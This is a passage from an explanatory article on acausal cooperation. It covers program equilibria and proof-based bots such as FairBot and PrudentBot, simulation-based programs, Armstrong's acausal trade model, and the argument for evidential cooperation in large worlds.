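Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could find these equilibria by trial and error. They used a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which a network must learn one elaborate function to cooperate and another to defect. Each network received −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. The two networks took turns adjusting to each other.

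In all 26 runs, networks that started from random settings generally ended up defecting. A network gains by cooperating with similar opponents only if its opponent already does the same, so neither of two random networks gains by starting. The researchers then trained each network beforehand to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated opponents, which taught it to cooperate with its copy and defect against the random opponents. After this training, the networks settled into partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, and the two players' payoffs typically differed by about 0.04.

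Ordinary learning can sustain this kind of cooperation once something else has started it, but not very well. The networks cooperated almost fully after the preliminary training, then partly unlearned this behavior when they played each other. They had also learned to tell copies from random networks, which is much easier than telling a cooperative opponent from a skilled one that would exploit them.

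This approach depends on a trustworthy signal about how the two policies treat the decision at hand. A mediator might supply one, or the agents might be able to see that they came from the same code. The principals can then cooperate for entirely causal reasons. Agents too far apart to receive such a signal have to estimate how alike they are by reasoning alone.

### Why expect strangers to be similar?

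*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that agents should expect some similarity between them before they have any evidence of it. The agent in this theory considers complete *universes*, each a program that generates both the agent's own actions and everything it perceives, including the behaviour of other agents. It initially gives more weight to simpler universes, halving the weight for each additional bit of program length.

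A universe in which two agents reason alike takes fewer bits to describe than one in which they reason in unrelated ways, because the program describing it can include their shared reasoning once and use it twice. The agent therefore gives such universes extra weight. When it considers an act, it shifts its beliefs towards universes in which it performs that act, and in many of these, similar agents perform it too. Agents often resemble each other in this way because they share an origin, such as a base model or genes, or because they have found the same solution to a similar problem.

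To measure the link, write *w* for the weight the agent gives to a hypothesis, π for its own policy and ν for its surroundings, including any other agents. The link in a particular universe is

log [ *w*(π and ν) / (*w*(π) × *w*(ν)) ]

This quantity is zero if the policy and the surroundings are independent. Its average over all universes is their *mutual information*, a standard measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. The researchers proved that the mutual information is always above zero for an agent that favours simple universes in this way. If the policy and the surroundings were independent in every universe, the agent would behave exactly like an ordinary one that regards itself as separate from the world.

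But *d* can be above zero and still be far below 1/2. Suppose that every policy takes 100 bits to write down, and that specifying that the other agent has the same policy as Ann takes 5 bits. Whatever her policy is, the universe with a copy of her then has 1/32 as much weight as all the universes in which the other agent has a policy of its own, so the chance of a copy is 1 in 33. If the other policies have no connection with hers, *d* is about 0.03, and she should defect in the running example.

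Evidence could change this quickly. Suppose Ann learns that the other agent gave the same answers as she did to five yes-or-no questions, and that an unrelated agent would match her on each one half the time. Each match doubles the odds that the other agent is a copy, so after five matches the odds are even and *d* is 1/2. A sixth match takes *d* over the threshold. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, apply the theory to AI agents that infer their similarity in this general way. Agents that can never observe each other have only the starting weights and whatever they can work out about how minds like theirs arise.

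The argument also depends on substantial assumptions. The researchers adopted the agent's evidential rule partly because it opens up new ways to cooperate, so the theory can't independently support evidential decision theory (EDT). Under the causal alternative they describe, an agent would update its beliefs on what it perceives but not on its own acts, and the link would make no difference to its choice. The agent must also give a nonzero probability to every act it might take, or it can't calculate what that act would be evidence for. Its hypotheses must include the true universe, with the agent itself inside it. This is hard to arrange, because when an agent models other agents that are modelling it, the model can easily become circular.

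An agent's policy can be linked to its surroundings even when the agents are not alike. For example, an agent could start with beliefs that tie its own policy to opponents who do the opposite. However, a strong link in these starting beliefs sometimes has no effect on the agent's predictions.

If the assumptions hold, the agent's predictions about what actually happens become accurate over time, but its beliefs about what would have happened otherwise may not. Two agents that have always cooperated have never seen what follows a defection, so each might go on cooperating because it believes in a link between their choices that doesn't exist. Two that have always defected might never find out that they could have had 2 points each by cooperating.

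## How can two agents each act on a prediction of the other without going round in circles?

Two agents don't have to be alike for their choices to be linked. Each might instead predict the other and cooperate only if it expects cooperation in return. This sounds circular. Suppose Ann and Ben will each cooperate if they predict that the other will. To predict Ben, Ann has to work out what he predicts about her, which depends on what she predicts about him, and so on without end. Looking for a pair of choices that fits both rules doesn't tell us what they will do, because they could both cooperate or both defect. If Ann keeps her rule but Ben wants to do the opposite of whatever she does, no pair fits.

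Game theorists and computer scientists study this problem by replacing the agents with programs. In the running example, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the other player gets 2. Ann and Ben now each submit a program that receives the other program's source code and then makes the choice. An obvious program to submit is a copycat, which runs the other program to see what it does against the copycat, then does the same. If both players submit it, Ann's program runs Ben's, which runs Ann's, and so on, so neither ever returns an answer. The copycat works if one player goes first. If Ben knows that Ann has submitted it, he can submit a program that always cooperates and get 2 points instead of 1.

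### Cooperating only with exact copies

A program can avoid the regress by comparing the other program's text with its own instead of predicting what the other will do. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He considered a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and otherwise defects.

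If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2 points. If Ben submits a program with any other text, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, so the pair is a **program equilibrium**, which is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. (Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each described the same program in the 1980s.) A causal decision theorist has no reason to object, since Ben's choice of program causes Ann's program to respond as it does.

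Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this type can support any outcome that gives every player at least their security level. Some of these outcomes are lopsided. For example, both players might submit a program that has Ann always cooperate and Ben cooperate 60% of the time, but defects if the other player submits anything else. Ann then gets 1.2 points and Ben gets 2.4, but Ann has no incentive to switch programs because she would get at most 1.

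However, such programs recognize each other only by their text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a comment added to the code, which doesn't change what the program does but makes the other program defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of these programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but would have to decide in advance who belongs on it. Looser checks of the text are easy to fool. In episode *49* of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld recalled a tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. He thought the winner had contained such words and defected anyway.

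### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work out for itself which other programs to cooperate with. Their **FairBot** searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe what programs do. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

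Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each is looking for a proof about the other's search for a proof, which seems to bring back the regress. His argument relies on **Löb's theorem**, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a system of axioms like Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true" for a particular statement P. Then, by the theorem, the system can prove P itself.

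This is surprising, because one would expect a good system to be able to prove that sentence about every statement, including false ones. Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent system of this kind can prove that it is free of contradictions. Suppose the system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. If we add the assumption that P is false, the enlarged system can prove that the original one has no proof of P, which amounts to proving that the enlarged system is free of contradictions. By Gödel's result, only a contradictory system can do that. The assumption that P is false therefore leads to a contradiction, so the original system can prove P.

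Suppose Ann and Ben each have a FairBot, perhaps written by different people. Let A be the statement that Ann's FairBot cooperates with Ben's, and B the statement that Ben's cooperates with Ann's.

1. If A is provable, Ben's FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of A and a proof of B from it.
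3. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 require only reading the two programs and some elementary logic, so Peano arithmetic can prove the sentence in step 3.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "A and B".
6. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

Mutual defection would have been just as consistent, but the FairBots cooperate because they search for proofs of cooperation. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic. If two programs each defected on finding a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperated, the same argument would show that both defect. Filan compared the search to a self-fulfilling prophecy, which means the programmer has to pick the right prophecy.

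FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different languages or search for proofs from different axioms, as long as the axioms have enough in common for the argument to work. However, nobody could run FairBot as described, because an unlimited search would never end when there is no proof to find. Andrew Critch proved that two versions that check only proofs up to a fixed length still cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell later proposed a program that tries to prove something easier, that *if* it cooperates, the other program will too. This is trivial to prove against an exact copy, because both halves of the statement are equivalent.

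### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 points when it could safely have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious fault, because many things in the world could be seen as unconditional cooperators. In their example, a person with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital but almost certainly won't, so it could be described as cooperating, yet people don't feel obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it.

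**PrudentBot** cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. It therefore defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot. It cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots, which meet both conditions. Like FairBot, it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The second test requires slightly stronger axioms. To show that FairBot would defect against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot won't find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano arithmetic contained a contradiction, it could prove anything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot assumes it for this test.

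Barasz and colleagues also proved that programs of this general kind need some test involving a third party. Suppose a program considers only what it can prove about how the other program will treat it. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates back, so the program cannot tell FairBot from CooperateBot.

Oesterheld has doubts about this particular test. Ann wants to know whether the other program would still cooperate if hers defected, and how it treats DefectBot is only a rough guide to that. But asking the question directly means supposing that a program does something it may provably not do, a problem FDT also has. Exploiting CooperateBot may also backfire. Someone could pick the opponent at random from a list that starts with CooperateBot, where each later program cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. A program that exploited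 CooperateBot would then lose out whenever it met the second program on the list.

### Searching for both proofs at once

FairBot and PrudentBot share another flaw. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including the statement that DefectBot will cooperate. Since both programs search only for proofs that would lead them to cooperate, they would cooperate with everyone.

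In December 2026 a contributor to LessWrong, transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*, proposed a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, looking for a reason to cooperate and a reason to defect at the same time, and acts on whichever it finds first. If the axioms are contradictory, what the program does then depends on the order of the search. Its two conditions are as follows:

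- It cooperates on finding a proof that "there is a proof that you cooperate".
- It defects on finding a proof that "a proof that you defect comes earlier in the list than any proof that I defect".

This program defects against DefectBot and cooperates with its copy, again by Löb's theorem. The author found the conditions by a brute-force computer search and admits having no rationale for them. The author's software ran out of time on the case of two copies, and the AI model Claude then found the missing step in the proof.

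The new program still cooperates with CooperateBot, and it runs forever if it finds neither proof. Very few mathematicians expect Peano arithmetic to be contradictory, so fixing this flaw probably makes no practical difference to programs that reason from it. The fix could matter more for an agent whose beliefs about others may well contradict each other.

### A small chance of cooperating regardless

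It may be impossible to prove much about what a large neural network will do, even with full access to it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, therefore prefer programs that work by running each other, like the copycat. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, had already found a simple way to stop the copycat from looping. With a small probability ε, his "ε-grounded FairBot" cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program to see how that program would act against it, and copies the result.

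Suppose both players submit this program with ε at 5%. Ann's program will probably run Ben's, which will probably run Ann's, and so on, but the chain has a 5% chance of ending at every level. The chance of at least *n* simulations is 0.95^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the programs are certain to halt. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 19. The last program in the chain cooperates without running a simulation, and each earlier program copies the move of the program it ran. Both players therefore cooperate every time, for any ε above zero.

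To see that this is an equilibrium, suppose Ann submits some other program, which cooperates with Ben's with probability *p*. Ben's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, so Ann can expect

1 − *p* + 2 × [ε + (1 − ε)*p*] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*

As long as ε is below 1/2, this is highest when *p* is 1. With ε at 5%, Ann gets 2 points by always cooperating and 1.1 by always defecting. Ben's program always cooperates if Ann's does, and cooperates with probability ε if hers doesn't, so *d* is 1 − ε. Requiring ε to be below 1/2 is therefore the same as the familiar requirement that *d* exceed 1/2. Here, though, *d* is high because Ben's program runs Ann's, and the two programs don't have to be alike.

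Oesterheld compares the grounded FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated prisoner's dilemmas that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. For the grounded FairBot, all the rounds but the last are simulated. Both strategies lose a little to a player who always defects. The grounded FairBot loses 0.05 points on average when ε is 5%.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the grounded FairBot also cooperates with the proof-based programs. If there is a proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates with the original FairBot, the original will find it and cooperate, and then the grounded one will cooperate too, whether or not it simulates the original. So if its cooperation is provable, it cooperates, and by Löb's theorem its cooperation is provable. Because the grounded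 FairBot occasionally cooperates even with DefectBot, PrudentBot needs a small change. It has to accept a proof that the other program would defect against DefectBot with high probability. The program that cooperates only with exact copies cooperates with none of these. So programmers who have never spoken may get cooperation even if they choose different methods, provided that their programs don't require the other's source code to match their own.

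With three players, each program has to run both of the others, and the simulations multiply faster than they end. If ε is 5%, the chance that the process ever finishes is at most about 5.3%. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. The position of the first number below ε sets how many simulated rounds a program runs. Before running the others, the program removes numbers from the front of the list, so each simulation has fewer rounds left and they all stop at the same place. These programs can support nearly every outcome that Tennenholtz's can, without comparing texts.

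Programs that simulate each other without a shared list of random numbers sometimes can't prevent cheating. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates can split 30 gold pieces equally, 10 each. If the first pirate cheats, he gets 14 pieces, and the other two can stop him only if both hire a lawyer. By cheating at random three-quarters of the time, he can average more than 10.6 pieces. The other pirates' programs simulate him with different random numbers, so often only one simulation shows him cheating and only one pirate hires a lawyer. Cooper and colleagues proved that no programs that work purely by simulation can prevent this. The problem doesn't arise in games like the running example, where each act adds a fixed amount to each player's score.

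### Agents who cannot read each other's code

All of these programs receive the other program's source code. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial part of their set-up, and say their results do not yet show that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. Some real agents are partly readable, such as governments, which Oesterheld notes publish the laws and constitutions they must follow. But agents in distant parts of the universe could only guess at each other's code.

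Wrong guesses would do a lot of damage to the grounded FairBot. Suppose that each time one agent models the other, there is a 10% chance that it pictures the wrong program, one that always defects. The probability *c* that an agent cooperates then satisfies

*c* = ε + (1 − ε) × 0.9 × *c*

With ε at 5%, *c* is only about 34%, because the chain of simulations is usually long and a single mistake in it makes the final answer defection. Even if only 1% of the guesses are wrong, *c* is about 84%. Raising ε shortens the chain, so there are fewer chances for a mistake, but it also makes the program easier to exploit.

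FairBot's method is less demanding in one way. The proof that two FairBots cooperate uses only the fact that each will cooperate if it can prove that the other does. So Ann wouldn't have to reconstruct Ben's mind in detail. She would only have to establish that he cooperates on finding that she will, and he would have to establish the same about her. However, a proof gives certainty, which Ann couldn't have about a distant stranger. Filan and Oesterheld both treat the proofs as a metaphor for having good beliefs about each other. Filan hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs but doesn't know whether it does.

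The dispute over causation also returns when Ben is too far away to see Ann's code. He can only estimate what agents like her would do, and her decision has no causal effect on his estimate, so CDT again recommends that she defect.

EDT's difficulty with partners whose moves are already known also arises again, because with a good enough model of Ben, Ann would know for certain what he will do. The programs avoid this because their programmers choose a rule before seeing the opponent's code, and each program then follows its rule whatever that code contains. An agent not programmed this way would have to be updateless to do the same.

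## How could distant strangers with different goals trade?

An agent in another galaxy can't show Ann its source code, and she may never find out whether it exists. Stuart Armstrong has a simple model of trade in this situation.

### Agents in separate rooms

Armstrong imagines a number of rooms, each of which may contain an agent. Every agent wants as much as possible of something. Ann might want more paintings and Ben more gardens, no matter which rooms contain them. Each can act only in their own room, where they can give up some of what they want in order to produce more of what another agent wants. The agents never meet or exchange messages. They may not know how many rooms there are, who is in them or what those agents want.

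Suppose there are just two rooms, and Ann and Ben both certainly exist. Helping is easy at first and then gets harder. When Ann has already given Ben *x* units of what he wants, giving him a little more means giving up *x* times that amount of what she wants. Ben is in the same position, and the model assumes that each will give exactly as much as the other. Ann therefore gains by giving more until she reaches 1 unit, where she would give up as much as she received in return. By then she has given up half a unit in total and received a whole one, so she is half a unit better off.

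Now suppose that each room contains an agent only with probability *q*. Ann knows that she exists, but not whether Ben does. For anything she gives, she can expect only *q* times as much in return, so she stops at *q* units, and so does Ben if he exists. She loses *q*²/2 by giving. She receives *q* units with probability *q*, or *q*² on average, so her expected net gain is *q*²/2.

| Chance that the other agent exists | Units each agent gives | Expected gain |
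| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.005 |

A partner who is ten times less likely to exist is therefore worth a hundred times less. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease". Ann is less likely to have a partner, and any partner she does have gives less because it doubts she exists. Doubts about what the other agent wants or whether it is willing to trade have a similar effect. More possible partners can make up for this. If Ann can help each partner separately with the same effort, a hundred partners who each have a 10% chance of existing are worth as much to her as one who certainly exists. She gains still more if a single act can help several of them.

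Armstrong excludes deals the agents might have wanted before they knew who they were. Ann could have been someone who wanted gardens, but that doesn't oblige her to promote gardens. Without this restriction, an agent that was updateless about its own goals might serve every goal that anyone could have had.

Ann can meet a copy of herself in the next room once both have chosen, but she can never meet one in another universe. Armstrong (2019) uses the phrase in his title, *"Fully" acausal trade*, for the second case. Agents who never meet can't reward or punish each other afterwards, so their trade depends entirely on the link between their choices. The model assumes this link without explaining where it comes from.

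### Prediction and similarity

Agents who can model each other in detail might cooperate the way two FairBots do, each cooperating because it finds that the other will. In *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a summary written for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies how to reduce suffering, Lukas Gloor points out that this requires the technology to simulate a stranger's decisions, which is why people mostly discuss it as something superintelligent AI systems might do.

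If Ben reasons as Ann does, however, she can use her own decision to predict his without examining his mind. Humans could try this today. But this approach, unlike detailed prediction, assumes that Ann's decision is a guide to what agents with different goals will do. Gloor considers this assumption far from trivial, but argues in its favour that what an agent wants need not affect how it reasons about getting it. For example, someone playing for apples and someone playing for money face the same decision if they want their prizes equally badly.

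Gary Drescher's "subjunctive reciprocity" also relies on similarity. Ann has reason to help someone in a weaker position because, if she would help, agents like her would probably help her when she is the weaker one. Oesterheld calls Drescher's discussion the most extensive he knows of. Drescher applied the idea to people on Earth. He thought that it gives even selfish people a reason to behave well, that people already act on it without being able to say why, and that it could serve as a basis for morality.

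Some experiments fit the idea that people already reason this way. In Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky's studies of the prisoner's dilemma, participants defected 97% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 84% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and only 63% when they didn't know. CDT can't easily explain this, because someone who would defect in either case has no causal reason to cooperate when they don't know which case they are in. It makes sense under EDT, because a choice is evidence about the other player's move only while that move is unknown. The usual explanation is that the participants were irrational, and Oesterheld himself doubts that acausal reasoning has much influence on daily life.

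He also doubts that it could be a basis for morality, because it gives Ann a reason to help only those who reason as she does. That leaves out animals, small children and people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It also seldom adds much on Earth, where there are relatively few people and most of them deal with each other repeatedly, so they already have ordinary reasons to cooperate. Oesterheld therefore applied the idea to the rest of the universe.

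### The argument for ECL

Suppose Ann cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a place where hardly any is left. She can use her resources either to reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or to build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. Someone in a distant galaxy cares only about art. Her world has plenty of art but also much suffering, which she could relieve with few resources. Both would be much better off if each worked on the other's goal. They can't agree to do so, but if they think alike, Ann's decision to help makes it more likely that the art lover helps too.

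Oesterheld generalized this example in 2017 under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality". Later writers call the proposal evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). His argument has roughly these steps:

1. The universe is so large that it contains a vast number of agents whom we can never contact.
2. Some of them reason about decisions much as we do but have different goals.
3. Some of these agents care about what happens in our part of the universe, and we care about what happens in theirs.
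4. They and we can work out roughly what the others want, and can sometimes do more for those goals than for our own.
5. In deciding what to do, an agent should take account of what its choice implies about similar agents, even though it can't cause them to do anything.
6. So when we can do much more for such agents' goals than for our own, we should, because similar agents are then more likely to do the same for ours.

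The first premise has good support in physics, although nobody can observe those distant regions. In 2003 the cosmologist Max Tegmark called an infinite space the simplest and most popular model of the universe. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe also keeps splitting into branches that cannot interact. Oesterheld adds that someone who thinks the universe has only a 50% chance of being very large should still act mostly as if it were, because her choice then matters far more. This depends on her goals, since someone who wants to raise the universe's *average* welfare has the most influence if the universe is small.

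Oesterheld supports the second premise by arguing that a decision theory tells agents how to achieve their goals, whatever those are. Twenty sadists playing to win time with a torture victim would have the same reason to cooperate with each other as twenty people playing for money. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik have very different values but both reject purely causal reasoning, so people with different goals can accept similar decision theories. Whether they also make the same decisions about ECL is a harder question.

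The third premise excludes many possible partners. Someone who cares only about their own experiences, or only about following certain rules themselves, gains nothing from good deeds in another galaxy. Even altruists tend to care less about distant events. As Oesterheld notes, most people would rescue a child drowning in front of them but give little to charities abroad. The argument still holds without these people if enough other agents remain.

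### Helping someone who cannot help you

Unlike ordinary trade, ECL doesn't require each party to give something to the other, directly or through a chain of other people. In one of Oesterheld's examples, six people stand in a circle, and each chooses once, without communicating, whether to take $2 or give the next person $5. Ann, one of the six, can't benefit the person who could benefit her. But if that person reasons as she does, her giving makes it more likely that she'll receive $5. She should give if this raises the chance by more than 2/5, which is the same calculation as in a two-person game.

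The argument still works if the circle becomes a long line in which nobody knows their position. Ann probably has someone behind her who is deciding in the same way. Cooperation can collapse if people know their positions. The first person has nobody behind them, so they keep the $2. The second realizes this and also keeps the money, and so on down the line. Updateless agents would still give.

Oesterheld applies this to a powerful civilization that discovers a primitive one. The primitive civilization can offer nothing in return, and the powerful one could destroy it and take its resources. But the powerful civilization may itself be primitive compared with a third, and if all three reason alike, its decision to spare the primitive one is evidence that the third will spare it. Gloor concludes more generally that Ann should help whichever goals she can help most, rather than look for the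 particular strangers who can help her, and expect that others well placed to help her goals will do the same.

If Ann makes an exception in her own favour, that is evidence that similar agents will do the same. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a player called Dennis decides that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Every other player has the same reasons to make an exception for their own name, so his reasoning is evidence that they will defect too. Pretending to help is no better, because it suggests that similar agents are also pretending. Ann can safely exclude agents who would never cooperate on the basis of such reasoning, since this rule excludes no cooperators. But if she tries to exclude others because it suits her, she has to expect similar agents to look for excuses to exclude her.

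### How strong must the links be?

Suppose that all the agents, including Ann, were certain to choose alike, and that each could help one randomly chosen stranger. Ann should then help whenever she could do more for the stranger's goals than for her own, giving her own goals no priority. In reality, the agents' choices would be much less closely linked, and Ann's might be linked less closely to some agents' choices than to others'.

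Suppose that a unit of effort yields 1 for Ann's goals or 3 for a stranger's. There are 1,000 distant agents who share her goals (the sharers) and 1,000 who all have a different set of goals (the others). They face the same choice as she does. As before, *d* is how much likelier an agent is to help given that Ann helps. If she decides to help the others, three things follow:

- She gives up 1 unit for her own goals.
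- Each sharer becomes likelier to help the others too, and so to stop working on her goals. This costs her 1,000 × *d*(sharers).
- Each of the others becomes likelier to help her goals, which gains her 3 × 1,000 × *d*(others).

Helping therefore pays when

3 × 1,000 × *d*(others) > 1 + 1,000 × *d*(sharers)

If *d*(sharers) is 0.1, the right-hand side is 101. With *d*(others) at 0.05, the left-hand side is 150, so Ann should help. With *d*(others) at 0.03, the left-hand side is 90, so she should work on her own goals. The threshold for *d*(others) is just under 0.034.

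Ann's own unit of effort hardly affects the result. Most of the loss to her goals comes from the sharers, who stop working on them when she does, so having more agents helps only up to a point. Suppose *d*(sharers) were 0.001 and *d*(others) were 0.0005. With 1,000 agents in each group, Ann's goals would gain 1.5 and lose 2 if she helped, but with a million in each, they would gain 1,500 and lose 1,001. Very weak links are therefore enough in a large universe, provided that they aren't much weaker with the others than with the sharers. If *d*(others) is less than a third of *d*(sharers), Ann should not help, no matter how many agents there are.

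The trade also has to benefit the others. Suppose only 100 distant agents share Ann's goals, while there are still 1,000 others. From her side, the trade would bring a gain of 150 against a loss of 11. But the others would gain only 15 and lose 101 by helping her side, so they have no reason to do it, and she has no reason to expect it. The two sides might still find a smaller exchange that suits both. Finding one is a bargaining problem, which Johannes Treutlein models in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023).

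### Are our choices linked to anyone's?

The argument now depends on numbers that nobody knows how to measure. Oesterheld stresses how weak the links could be and still matter. Suppose that 99.99% of agents have no link to us, and that our cooperating raises the chance that each of the remaining billion cooperates by one percentage point. We can then expect 10 million more agents to cooperate. He denies that this is a gamble on a tiny chance of an enormous prize. If the agents decide mostly independently of one another, the total is fairly predictable, just as someone who draws thousands of balls from a box can be confident of getting some of a rare colour.

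That reply works for one kind of uncertainty, but the 1% might instead be the probability Ann assigns to reasoning like hers being linked to *any* of these agents. In that case either all billion are linked to her or none are, and she is again gambling on a small chance. The reply also doesn't address the ratio between the two groups.

Gloor supports ECL but thinks it may be extremely rare for even two humans to be similar enough to cooperate on these grounds. Two people who both find superrationality convincing may differ in countless other ways, and he admits that it is very hard to tell which ones matter. He relies on the universe being large enough to contain agents who match us in the ways that do. But the agents who match Ann best may be near-copies of her, who also share her goals. If 200 of the 1,000 sharers in the example were exact copies, *d*(sharers) would be at least 0.2, and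 *d*(others) would have to be above 6.7%. Oesterheld is sceptical of this worry because agents with all kinds of minds and goals could use the same decision theory. But even agents who use the same decision theory as Ann might not reach the same conclusion about helping strangers.

If Ann helps strangers because she finds the argument for ECL convincing, her choice gives her no evidence about agents who have never thought of it or who find it silly. Her choice is therefore evidence about far fewer agents than there are intelligent beings in the universe.

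Some links might even be negative, so that Ann's cooperation made other agents more likely to defect. Oesterheld thinks such agents are rare, because it is hard to see why evolution would produce minds that take reasoning like ours and reverse its conclusion. Mathematics also limits how negative the links can be on average. If Ben always does the opposite of Ann, and Carl always does the opposite of Ben, then Carl always does the same as Ann. In a group of *n* agents who each either cooperate or defect, the average covariance between two agents' choices (a measure of how far they vary together) can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is about −0.00025 for a thousand agents. So agents in a large group can't be strongly opposed to one another on average, though Ann might still be an exception.

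A more practical problem is that learning about others weakens the links between their choices and ours. An evidential agent that learned how many distant civilizations cooperate would lose its reason to join them, just as Ann does once she has seen Ben's move. Oesterheld's remedy is to be updateless. He notes that without this, even research into whether the bargain benefits us could be harmful, since a group that finds out it would lose from it has a reason to drop out.

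### What would distant agents want?

Ann can't help strangers without some idea of what they value. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, meaning that a future designed around nearly all of them could be worthless if it left out just one. In his example, a mind with no sense of boredom replays a single perfect experience forever. If alien values are equally fragile, our attempts to serve them might achieve almost nothing.

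Oesterheld thinks this overstates the danger. A universe of repetitive happiness may be dull, but it is much better than one full of suffering. We also don't need to hit one particular target, because benefiting many of the agents who would cooperate is enough. He thinks the study of evolution gives weak evidence about what those agents value. Few aliens will care about the Bible or the United States, but many probably care about satisfying the preferences of others, because evolution tends to select for cooperation among creatures that can return favours.

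Oesterheld argues that Ann's certainty about her own goals is no reason to pursue only those, because she doesn't know how common they are in the universe. People on Earth want many different things, so she has no reason to assume that her goals are more widespread than other people's. Gloor similarly suggests starting with the values we can observe on Earth, since some other parts of the universe are probably similar to ours.

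These answers make it plausible that Ann could do strangers some good, but ECL only works if she can do them much *more* good than she could do for her own goals. Suppose that agents in the worked example understand each other so poorly that they waste half of their help. The 3 becomes 1.5, and with *d*(others) at 0.05 the gain falls from 150 to 75, which is less than the loss of 101.

### Infinitely many strangers

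If the universe is infinite, it probably contains infinitely many agents of every kind, and infinite amounts of happiness and suffering. Nothing Ann does can then change the total, so every act seems exactly as good as every other. Philosophers call this problem *infinitarian paralysis*. Gloor replies that it would be equally damaging to any ethical view that adds up good and bad outcomes, so it isn't a special problem for ECL. That is fair, though ECL depends more than most practical proposals on the universe being very large.

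Acausal influence might make the problem easier or harder. Through similar agents, Ann's choice could make an infinite difference even though each of those agents affects only a finite region. Oesterheld leaves the problem open but expects a solution to preserve most conclusions from the finite case. The worked example suggests one way this might happen. With infinitely many agents, both sides of the inequality are infinite, but Ann could still compare the gains and losses in an average region, and she would again need *d*(others) to be more than a third of *d*(sharers). Comparing them this way is a substantial assumption. A more extreme theory, on which every possible world exists, causes further trouble because everything then happens somewhere whatever anyone does.

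### The evidentialist's wager

The remaining premise is the decision theory. If Ann follows CDT, she can accept the other premises and still see no reason to help distant strangers, because helping them doesn't cause anyone to help her. But as Carlsmith pointed out, she does have reason to commit now to cooperating with any copies that other people later make of her. Oesterheld notes that if the many-worlds interpretation is true, near-copies of her arise constantly, so CDT supports a weak version of ECL. That version covers only agents who descend from Ann after she commits, however, and most of them will want roughly what she wants.

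*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that altruists should usually act on EDT even if they think CDT is probably right. In its version of Newcomb's problem, one box contains a dose of a cure for a fatal disease. The second contains ten doses if a reliable predictor expected the chooser to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. If the predictor is almost perfect, taking only the second box saves about 9 more lives than taking both according to EDT, while taking both saves 1 more life according to CDT.

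Suppose Ann is 95% confident in CDT and 5% confident in EDT, and weighs the stakes by her confidence. Taking both boxes then has the higher weighted stakes, at 0.95 to 0.45. But in a large universe many similar agents face similar choices, and an altruist also cares about the lives those agents save. If Ann's choice is evidence that another hundred of them will choose as she does, the stakes under EDT rise to 909 lives. Under CDT they remain at 1, because she has no causal effect on the others. Taking one box is now favoured by about 45 to 0.95. The same argument favours FDT over CDT, to the extent that the agents share Ann's reasoning.

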